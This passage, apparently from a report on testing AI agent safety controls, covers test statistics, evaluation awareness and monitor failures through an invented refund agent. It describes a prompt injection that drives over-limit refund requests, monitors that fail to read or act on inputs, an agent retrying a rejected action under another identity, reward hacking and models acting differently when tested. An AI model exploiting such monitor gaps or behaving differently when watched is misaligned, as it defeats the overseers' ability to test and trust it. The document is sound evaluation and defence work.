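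Of the software's 240 passing tests, 220 come from running the same 55 cases through four groups of tests. Gupta also timed 82,500 evaluations of each configuration to measure speed, and notes that these add no distinct cases.

*DSA* (Zhu and Shi, 2026) reports a larger suite for an agent system that researches stocks. All 1,457 selected tests passed, with mocks in place of live services. Zhu and Shi selected the tests after exploratory runs, project contributors wrote them, and many exercise related parts of the code. The paper describes the counts as executed test cases, not independent observations. Putting 1,457 into the zero-failure formula therefore wouldn't show that the system fails less than about 0.2% of the time, and the paper doesn't claim this. Zhu and Shi also say that mocked services can't establish the quality of the research with live data or models.

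Even the narrow result depended on which version of a software library was installed. One test timed out with a newer version that the project permitted at the time, so the recorded run used an older one. A user who installed the newer version could not learn about the timeout from the suite's size or its perfect score.

### VeriWeave Govern

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tests an enforced control on a much larger synthetic benchmark. VeriWeave sits between an agent and its tools and decides, without using a language model, whether to allow each proposed action, deny it or send it to a human for review. A rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. VeriWeave sends an action to review if evidence such as a change ticket is missing or if the rules don't cover the action.

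The benchmark uses 30 seeds, the starting numbers for a random case generator. Each seed produces 2,000 cases, making 60,000 in total across five business settings. An oracle, a program containing the intended rules, supplies the right answer to each case. Some cases include attacks, such as forged signatures, out-of-date documents, or many weak documents in place of the one the rules require.

VeriWeave agreed with the oracle on 98.88% of cases. None of its errors allowed an action that the oracle would have denied or sent for review, and no attack succeeded. Two conventional permission systems, based on users' roles and attributes, let through 71% and 86% of the attacks. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues note that these systems could not represent the rules about evidence, so the comparison doesn't establish that VeriWeave is better in general.

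The researchers also removed VeriWeave's functions one at a time. Without the evidence requirement, 57% of attacks succeeded. Without the rule that denials take priority, the system wrongly allowed about 21% of all cases. These results give some confidence in the benchmark itself, because its cases can evidently expose a broken control.

It would be a mistake to apply the zero-failure formula with n = 60,000, which would give a limit of about one wrongly allowed action in 20,000. Many of the cases called for no intervention, so there were fewer than 60,000 demands. More importantly, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues note, the generator can't reproduce the ambiguity, office politics and undocumented practices of real organisations. They calculate their uncertainty across the 30 seeds to avoid what they call "the fiction that all 60,000 cases are independent draws from a real deployment".

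A more basic limitation is that the oracle contains the same rules that VeriWeave enforces, so high agreement shows that the programmers implemented the rules correctly, but not that the rules are right. Two people independently labelled a separate set of 150 invented cases, based on EU and Austrian law, and agreed on all of them. VeriWeave matched their labels on 120 cases. In the other 30, it sent an action for review that both people would have allowed. The labels from the development stage differed from the human labels on the same 30 cases, which suggests that the code implemented the rules correctly but the rules were too cautious.

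A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human labels on 146 of the 150 cases and allowed nothing the people would have stopped. This doesn't make it the safer control, because only 70 of the cases called for a denial or a review. Even if those 70 were a random sample of real demands, the upper limit on the rate of wrongly allowed actions would be about 4%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also note that the result comes from one model in one configuration.

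### Rare failures of language models

Kaur's main concern is how rare harmful outputs can be before a test that finds none stops being informative. The table gives the probability that a model produces no harmful output in a test of a given size, for several true rates of harmful output. The smallest test has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

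| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur examined eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough that a model that does harm once in 100 prompts is unlikely to complete one without a harmful output. A model that does harm once in 10,000 prompts would complete even the largest suite without a harmful output 81% of the time. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, the result supports an upper limit of 0.57% on its rate of harm, or about one in 174 prompts. Kaur argues that developers should report this limit instead of saying that they observed no harmful outputs.

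Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose the reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to do harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 44%. With a maximum of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is still half as high. For such rare failures, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for ever larger benchmarks.

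A more discriminating test can provide far more evidence than a larger one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails once against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much, if unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000. However, to know how discriminating a campaign is, testers have to try it on a model they know is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

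Smarter sampling may also make rare failures easier to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where generating responses and counting failures would take too much computing. Its method breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead keep moving the computing budget towards half-written responses that look more likely to end in the failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling. Kaur assumes roughly independent trials in setting limits, and accepts that an adaptive method with better scaling would move them. These methods can improve the estimate for the test prompts,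 but they don't estimate how often failures will occur on the prompts that users will send.

Kaur measured part of that gap by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public set of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Average similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 within the benchmarks, depending on the method, and 0.057 or 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Without some further reason to think that the test resembles real use, a clean test result sets no limit on the rate of harm in use.

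This finding needs some care because most users aren't attackers, so a collection of attacks ought to differ from ordinary conversation. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could be far from everyday use and still close to real attacks. Kaur also says the mathematics is old. The rates of harm are assumptions taken from sparse published estimates. Checking how well the benchmarks represent real attacks would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than adding prompts to the existing benchmarks.

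## Integration evidence and models that recognise a test

Sending real attacks straight to the payment check can't show whether the agent's refunds ever reach that check, even if the collection of attacks is complete. To find out, the tester has to run the agent's actual model with its prompt, tools, permissions and controls in an environment where no money can move.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating agents. They argue that failures often arise from the way a planner, memory, tools and users interact, so testing each component separately is not enough to show how the whole system behaves. This claim is their own synthesis rather than a counted result, and a single reviewer screened the papers. The refund agent fits their argument, because its store-credit tool and payment check each worked as intended but together let it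 exceed the limit.

### What the assembled system adds

After an integration run, the tester can compare the test ledger with the control's log. Every payment in the ledger should have a matching decision in the log, and a payment without one bypassed the control. The comparison covers only the routes the agent took during the run, so the tester should also list everything the agent's account has permission to do.

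The next check is whether the rest of the system acts on the control's decision. This is nearly automatic for the payment check, because the same code either refuses a refund or pays it. The screening model, however, only returns an answer, so other software has to read "reject" and stop the payment. A test of the screening model alone doesn't cover that software.

The tester also needs to know what happens when a control breaks. If the screening model takes too long to answer, the system might hold the refund or issue it by default. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) propose testing this by injecting faults such as timeouts, partial replies and out-of-date data where an agent connects to outside services, and measuring how often the system contains the damage. They have not yet reported any results.

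The framework includes a control that can allow, block or rewrite an action. Rewriting needs its own test. If a control cuts a $700 refund to $500, the ledger should show $500, and the agent should not send the remaining $200 separately. Using the real model matters most in this test, because a script won't try to get around the control or promise the customer that the money is on its way.

### Wiring faults between control and system

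A control and an agent can both work while the connection between them fails. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) describes a case in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding controls to language-model applications. A detector found a forbidden pattern in the model's output and reported a match, but the toolkit let the output through because no code turned the match into a decision to block. The failure was repaired by adding that code.

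Liao looked for similar faults in public records of software repairs, including 195 promising references that he labelled by hand. A case counted only if it met six conditions:

- he could identify the versions before and after the repair;
- there was evidence that the developers meant the control to cover the affected path;
- the test placed a known item, such as a forbidden tool name, only on the part of the software that the repair changed;
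- the monitor actually ran in the older version;
- the older version missed the item or failed to act on it;
- the repaired version fixed that same failure.

He left out both obvious crashes and faults that made the software block too much. Eighteen cases from 11 groups of projects met the conditions. The table shows his four families of fault, each with an invented equivalent for the refund agent.

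| Liao's name | What went wrong | Cases | Equivalent in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The information was attached to an object that the monitor didn't read | 5 | The amount sits in an inner part of the request, and the screening model receives only the outer part |
| Adapter | The monitor's result never became an action | 5 | The screening model answers "reject" and the payment goes ahead |
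| Authority | Two records described one event, and the monitor used the wrong one | 4 | The screening model reads the agent's summary instead of the payment request |
| Surface | The software accepted a kind of input that the monitor didn't cover | 4 | Customers can send photographs, but the monitor reads only text |

The surface cases show how a change in a framework, the shared software on which developers build agents, can leave a monitor without the data it is supposed to check. Suppose a framework starts to accept images or a new request format, but assembles this material after the monitor has run. The monitor still runs and is still listed as active in the settings, but it receives empty or incomplete data, detects no problem and lets the request continue. In five representative cases from across the families, Liao found that ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault.

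Each of the 18 cases shows a failing version of a control and a repaired one, but no earlier version that worked. In eight cases, developers had not yet connected an existing policy to a newly supported kind of input, so the control may never have worked on that input.

Fourteen of the 18 cases affected an enforcement decision. In five of these, the control let through content that the repaired version blocks, filters or rewrites. In three, the agent continued when it should have stopped or waited for a human. In the other six, a limit, a rule update or a call to the control did not take effect. The remaining four cases affected information sent to a verifier, a safety prompt or a log.

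These counts don't show how common such faults are, as Liao says, because he chose cases he could reproduce reliably. He found none in a random batch of 55 software changes. In a later pass over 300 recent proposed changes, with the rules fixed in advance, he confirmed one and was still working on three. The paper is also a single-author preprint. It does establish that the fault occurs in unrelated projects, in several programming languages, and that a team can miss it while all its usual tests pass.

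Liao's remedy is a small test he calls a canary contract, which is unrelated to a canary release. The tester puts a harmless marked item only in the part of the software that changed, then checks separately whether the monitor received it and whether the right action followed. After a framework update, the retailer could send an over-limit refund through the new request format alone. If the amount also appeared in the old format, the screening model could read it there, and the test would pass without checking the new one. Liao's own tests leave out the model's choices, so they are synthetic tests of connected parts. The retailer should repeat the check with the whole agent in place.

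### Reading the final state

An agent's reply is not reliable evidence of what it did. In *AgentEval*, Gao (2026) starts with a refund agent that reports success and asks whether the money moved exactly once and whether the agent changed only the authorised order. The agent could send the same message after one payment, two payments or none, so the tester has to compare the ledger and the orders table before and after the run, using records that the agent cannot edit.

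Srivastava's invented refund agent shows why the record of tool calls matters too. In 3 of 20 scenarios, a planted note in a retrieved document leads the agent to request a refund above its limit, while its reply to the customer may look reasonable. With the server-side check in place, the ledger supports the claim that no money went out. But the attack still produces these requests, so the tester can see from the tool calls that the model is still open to it and count how many requests reached the check.

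Gao reports a real run with the same structure. An agent working for a user called Alice tried to close a ticket under another identity. The simulated environment rejected the request, and nothing changed. The agent then used Alice's identity and succeeded. A tester who looked only at the final state would miss the rejected attempt, and one who counted every request as a completed action would report a violation that never happened.

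Sometimes the records don't show whether a run met its requirements, and the tester needs a way to report that. Gao ran agents 32 times in small simulated worlds, and 30 runs finished. AgentEval and a separately written checker agreed on all 30: 23 satisfied their requirements, two violated them and five were unresolved. In the unresolved runs, the agent had asked for clarification and received no trusted answer. A check of the final goal alone would have counted both the violations and the unresolved runs as failures. Gao kept the two interrupted runs in the results as interruptions and did not replace them with new attempts.

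In a separate exercise, Gao removed necessary information from copies of 192 run records. A simple checker marked every copy as a failure, although the agents had achieved the goal in 187 of the original runs. A checker that first tested whether the record was complete marked them all "unknown". For a safety control, the opposite mistake of treating missing information as a success is more dangerous. If the ledger fails to load and the test program records "no payment found", the control appears to have passed.

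### VERA, a system for testing agents at scale

Writing a starting state and a check for every case takes a lot of work, most of which Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) automated in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*. Their system, VERA, used a language model to sort about 800 research papers into 124 kinds of risk, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment. It then combined one item from each list into a specific violation, such as exposing a protected password through a code-hosting service. This produced 39,078 candidates, of which 1,600 became working test cases.

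Each case has a violation to look for, a starting state and a short program that checks whether the violation happened. Each run uses a fresh, isolated set of 12 software containers, which include the agent and working services for email, code hosting, payments, messaging and web search. A gateway records every tool call. A second model plays the attacker for up to ten turns and adapts to what the agent does.

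VERA's checking program first examines the final state of the environment. If that is inconclusive, it uses the record of tool calls. It uses the agent's reply only when the words themselves are the violation, for example when the agent discloses a password. Feng and colleagues chose this order because an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong.

The tests covered four agent frameworks. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the checking program confirmed that the attacker's goal was achieved. The last row instead shows the percentage in which it confirmed that an ordinary task was completed.

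| Setting | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the user's messages | 95.2 | 91.1 | 82.8 | 93.4 | 90.6 |
| Attacker also alters tool results | 93.1 | 95.8 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary task, no attack | 80.1 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.5 |

The success rates are very high, but they describe runs against a persistent attacker, not the share of everyday conversations that end in harm. Feng and colleagues attribute the 20-point gap between ordinary tasks and user-message attacks to the attacker's ability to adapt, but the gap also reflects a difference in how hard the two tests are to pass. An ordinary task succeeds only if the agent gets every required step right, while an attack needs just one violation.

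VERA may report too many violations or too few. A language model wrote the starting states and checking programs, so some of them may be wrong. When the attacking model reports that it failed, VERA skips the check and records no violation, so it could miss some. The design is still a good one for a retailer to copy, especially the order in which it consults the evidence. But VERA doesn't run the same attacks with and without an added control, so its results can't show how much a control helps.

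### Comparing runs with and without the control

An on/off contrast measures this directly. The tester provokes the same failures with the control off and with it on, and compares how often harm follows. The runs with the control off belong in an isolated environment, because nobody should disable, for example, a payment limit in a working shop for a test.

Srivastava gives an invented example with 12 harmful outcomes in 40 attempts without the control and 1 in 80 attempts with it. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for those counts.

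| Control | Harmful outcomes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 12 of 40 | 30% | 16.6% to 46.5% |
| On | 1 of 80 | 1.25% | 0.03% to 6.8% |

The evidence supports a claim, with at least 95% confidence, that the control removes at least 59% of the harm. This calculation allows for the possibility that chance made the control look better in both sets of runs. It divides the highest plausible rate with the control, 6.8%, by the lowest plausible rate without it, 16.6%, which gives 0.41. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong in the unfavourable direction, so the chance that either is wrong in that direction is at most 5%. The observed rates, 1.25% with the control and 30% without it, suggest a reduction of about 96%, but they come from two small samples.

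Most of the uncertainty comes from the attempts with the control on, where the upper limit is more than five times the observed rate. If the tester ran 320 of these attempts instead of 80 and saw four harmful outcomes, the observed rate would be the same, but the cautious ratio would fall from 0.41 to about 0.19. Extra attempts are therefore more useful with the control on than with it off.

The runs with the control off also show whether the attacks work. If none of the 40 uncontrolled attempts had caused harm, finding no harm with the control on would be almost no evidence that the control works. The specialist agents in the trials by Stettler and colleagues nearly always behaved properly without an enforced limit, so adding one could have changed very few outcomes.

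As Srivastava notes, the tester can attribute the difference to the control only if nothing else differs between the two sets of runs. The model version, prompt, starting state and mix of attacks must all match. This is harder with an adaptive attacker, who sends different messages after a refusal. The tester can still use the same attacker, instructions and number of turns in both sets, and treat the attacker's response to the control as part of the result.

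The same kind of comparison can also test two controls together. Suppose the prompt instruction fails on 10% of attacks and the screening model on 20%. Both would fail on 2% of attacks if their failures were independent, but could both fail on as many as 10% if the same persuasive text works on both models. Running them together in the assembled system measures the joint failure rate without assuming that the failures are independent.

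### How often models recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. This assumption may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it believes, correctly or not, that it is being tested. OpenAI states that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

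Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by looking for mentions of a test in a model's written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise, from 20% to 80% over training, in the system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results come from different tests and models, so they don't form a trend.

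A count of such statements gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to judge which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest.

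Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest, although Anthropic's models also differ in size. Small differences in score don't mean much, because which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings and could change the ranking. The method also measures how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the question during a task.

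### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. When Apollo Research and OpenAI added or removed a model's reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions changed. Other work found that models that mention a test often behave more safely. But Knecht and colleagues added and removed such statements in open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and found small effects at most.

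These results can all be right, because they concern different models and different behaviours. They mostly concern awareness that is explicit in a model's output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that knowledge about tests acquired in training may make models behave more safely even when their output never mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, concludes that no single measure captures evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. It also cites a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

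Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A tester who finds that a model recognises the test therefore doesn't know whether it would behave better or worse in real use.

### What awareness does to the inference

Suppose the retailer relies on the sentence in the prompt, which is a model-dependent control. The agent breaks the rule in 10% of attacks when it takes the conversation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester will observe a failure rate of 2%. A run of 299 clean trials would normally put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Here only about 60 of those trials would show how the agent treats customers, which raises the bound to about 5%. The tester can't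 simply correct for this, because nobody knows what share of tests the agent recognises.

More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that a finite set of behavioural tests can't establish how a model behaves outside them if the model responds to cues associated with testing. The cues need not identify a test with certainty, and the model need not intend to deceive. It may just be reacting to the tidy wording of test prompts, and test results can't distinguish this from deliberately behaving well for the examiner.

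The evidence for the server-side payment check is much stronger, because the check returns the same result whatever the model believes about its surroundings. A model that recognises the test can still send fewer over-limit requests, so a run with no failures may have exercised the check only a few times. The tester can fix this by counting the over-limit requests that reach the check and sending extra ones directly to the server.

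An agent that behaves well because it recognises a test won't look for other ways to pay a customer, so an integration run in which no payment bypasses the check is still weak evidence that every payment passes through it. The retailer has to examine the agent's permissions and the routes to the bank to establish that.

### Making tests more realistic

Testers can also try to remove the cues, but first they need to know where the cues come from. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), began with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code. The researchers summarised the real tasks and reran them inside test software. By comparing the original records with the reruns and with ordinary tests, they could separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A retailer could do the same with last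 month's complaints, to learn whether its invented customers or its test shop reveals the test to the model.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, try to improve the simulation itself. In one technique, the simulator drafts several possible next steps, asks a copy of the model under test how to make them more realistic, and continues with the draft that looks most like real use. They report that automated methods can make tests more realistic, and that using extra computing to improve realism compares favourably with using it to run more test attempts. The technique depends on the model giving useful and honest advice about what looks artificial.

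A more direct approach is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes a recent ChatGPT conversation with identifying details removed, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model, which the team checks after release by repeating the measurement on real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

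The main comparison is with prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the selected prompts. Signs of evaluation awareness were also about as common in the simulated conversations as in real traffic, and far less common than in traditional tests.

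The forecasts of actual rates were weaker, usually falling within a factor of two to five of the real figure. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, they were closer than a guess that nothing would change, but on the main statistical measure they were no better than that guess overall. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

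The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This matters for anyone testing an agent, because tools that depend on outside information are especially hard to reproduce. The main study also left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, so its good results come mainly from ordinary chat.

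Outside testers rarely have access to a company's conversations. OpenAI tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats two to three years older than the traffic it was predicting. The forecasts were weaker but still useful. They were worse where current use differed most from the old chats, especially for technical misbehaviour and misbehaviour by agents. A refund agent is one of these cases, so the retailer's own recent complaints would probably make a better test than any public collection.

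## Live evidence and the limits of experience in use

Once the refund agent is serving customers, the retailer can see what they write instead of guessing. This matters because testers usually look for problems they already have in mind. Williams and colleagues warn that a new model can bring new kinds of misbehaviour, which its developers may discover only after release. However, live evidence accumulates slowly, and it can mislead a retailer that doesn't notice when a control fails.

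### Where live evidence comes from

The most obvious source of live evidence is production monitoring. The retailer records each refund request, the control's decision and any payment that follows, and compares its ledger with the bank statement. These records cover conditions that are hard to reproduce in a test, such as the busiest shopping day of the year, when the approval service slows down and hundreds of refunds wait for approval.

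A staged release extends a canary release to a growing share of customers, and the retailer withdraws the new version if monitoring finds a problem. The retailer can release controls this way as well as agents. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform for guardrails, which are controls that detect and block attacks on language models. Several versions run side by side and none changes after release, so the operator can try a new version in shadow mode, move customers to it gradually and return to the old one immediately. With fixed versions, the retailer could also identify exactly which screening model made each decision.

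The retailer can also deliberately challenge the running system. For example, an employee could pose as a customer and ask for $1,200, using a bank account the retailer owns so that no money is lost if the payment goes through. This tests the real payment server with its real permissions. As with hand-written test cases, the retailer should count these attempts separately from those of real customers.

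Incident records describe failures that somebody noticed. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they rarely include how often the same control worked, so they seldom give a failure rate. Their quality also varies. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has a summary labelled as AI-generated and a notice that the entry doesn't represent the OECD's official views. A reviewer who wanted to rely on it should go back to the company's own account.

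### The version customers actually get

Live evidence comes from the system customers use, even if its documentation is inaccurate. This is an important advantage because a company that buys access to a model often can't tell whether the supplier's published safety tests apply to the version it receives.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. No provider published all three things an outsider would need to link a safety evaluation to the system being served: a version number for the evaluated model, a matching identifier that users can see, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests.

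The researchers also ran four small probes of deployed systems. They found that behaviour could vary with the language of the request, the service used to reach the model, and time. They couldn't say what caused the differences, because no public information linked the deployed systems to particular evaluated versions.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) similarly found that none of nine developers gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. All nine use versioned model names, and seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic names a fixed version that customers can request, and some of the figures in its report come from other internal versions. A single rater scored the developers, although a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only public information, so developers may well keep better records internally.

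The obstacle doesn't seem to be technical. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files. An evaluator who writes down the hash can check later whether the files have changed.

Without such a check, the same name may refer to different models over time. Abraham and Bucknall report that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even the same model can behave differently depending on how a provider serves it. *The name is not the model*, a forum post, describes a test in which a model reached through one route cited, in about one refusal in ten, a refusal rule that was not in its logged prompt. It never did so through another route. A user could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of software had supplied it.

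If the retailer's agent called its model by a name like "deepseek-chat", its logs would still show accurately how the agent had treated customers but could mix results from several models. This mixing matters for the two model-dependent controls, but not for the payment check.

### Only demands count

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and 0.1% of them are attempts to get more than $500 without approval. Then only 10 requests a day test the control, and the other 9,990 provide no evidence about whether it can stop a payment.

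The zero-failure formula for synthetic tests also applies here if the demands are independent and the system doesn't change. The table shows how long the retailer has to wait for each limit, at 95% confidence.

| Demands with no failure | Time at 10 demands a day | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 3 days | 10% |
| 299 | 30 days | 1% |
| 2,995 | 300 days | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | About 8 years | 0.01% |

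In 300 days the agent handles three million refunds. If the retailer put that number into the formula, it would get a limit of about one in a million, which is 1,000 times too low.

One control can also reduce the number of demands on another. If the prompt instruction stops nine out of ten over-limit attempts, only one a day reaches the payment server. The server's check would then take about eight years to receive 2,995 demands. Testers can make up the shortfall by sending extra requests straight to the server, as in an integration test.

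The retailer also has to decide what counts as a demand on each control. This is easy for the payment check, because the server can log every unapproved request above $500. For the prompt instruction, a demand is a customer's attempt to get the agent to break the rule. Someone has to find those attempts in the conversations, including the ones where the agent refused and requested no payment. A series of attempts by one customer counts as a single trial, as in a test with human attackers.

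Live use provides little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose the approval service is down for one hour in every 30 days. Of the roughly 3,000 demands in 300 days, only about four would arrive during an outage. Even if the control stopped all four, its failure rate during outages could still be as high as 53%. Synthetic tests therefore remain the better evidence of how the control performs during outages.

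### Failures that nobody detects

A count of failures includes only those that somebody noticed. If the payment server wrongly pays $1,200 and no one finds out, the retailer's records show no failure for that day.

Customers will not reliably report the mistake. A customer who receives too little money will probably complain, but one who receives too much has a good reason to keep quiet. The retailer therefore needs a monitor, such as a program that compares payments with approvals or an employee who checks a sample of payments.

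Let p be the control's failure rate and d the share of failures that the monitor detects. Each demand produces a detected failure with probability pd, so the chance of seeing none in n demands is (1 − pd)^n. At confidence level c, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes:

p = (1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)) / d

The limit for an imperfect monitor is the limit for a perfect monitor divided by the imperfect monitor's detection rate. The table shows the effect at 95% confidence, assuming the monitor is equally likely to miss each failure.

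| Share of failures detected | Limit after 2,995 demands with no detected failure | Time needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 300 days |
| 50% | 0.2% | 600 days |
| 10% | 1% | About 8 years |
| 1% | 10% | About 82 years |

With a monitor that detects one failure in ten, 300 days of records provide no more evidence than 30 days with a perfect monitor. If the retailer doesn't know the detection rate at all, a record with no detected failures sets no limit on the failure rate. The same correction applies when the monitor finds failures. If it detects half of all failures and finds three, the best estimate is six in total.

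The retailer can estimate the detection rate by planting failures. It could bypass the check, send 20 unapproved refunds above $500 to its own accounts, and count how many the monitor reports. If the monitor reports all 20, its detection rate is at least 86% at 95% confidence. The limit after 2,995 clean demands then rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%. Because this result combines two 95% limits, the retailer can claim only 90% confidence in it.

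Planted failures show how well a monitor detects real ones only if both are about equally easy to find. Suppose a payment check should block refunds over $500, and a customer asks for £450, which is worth more than that. If the check ignores the currency, it reads 450 and approves the refund. A monitor that reads the same field and makes the same mistake will never detect this kind of failure, even if it found all 20 planted refunds in dollars. It's therefore safer for the monitor to use a separate source, such as the amount that left the bank account.

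### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the retailer completes its 300 days with no failures and a perfect monitor. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examine how long such a record is likely to continue. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant average rate, and that the observer begins with no idea what the rate is. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of going a further time t without one is:

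t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 300 clean days the retailer has an even chance of another 300. It has a 91% chance of another 30 clean days and about an 8% chance of another ten clean years.

An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can expect it to run longer without failure, but those reasons have to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers can test for only 1,000 hours but want an even chance that the system will last a million hours. Before the test begins, they essentially have to believe that the system will last that long.

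Repairing faults as they appear brings smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also stress that reliability depends on where people use the software. If a supplier points to a clean record at other shops, the retailer should ask whether customers there make similar requests.

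*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives an extreme example from aviation. If a system may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

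Similar arithmetic applies to driverless cars, as Kalra and Paddock argued in 2016. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive nearly 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take about 11 years to cover that distance.

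The refund check doesn't have to meet such standards, and it is also much easier to test. Butler and Finelli show that testing can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that handles few requests in use and answers each one quickly in a test. To support a limit of one failure in a million, the payment check needs about three million demands without a failure. These would take about 820 years to arrive at 10 a day, but a tester can run them in three and a half days if each test takes a tenth of a second.

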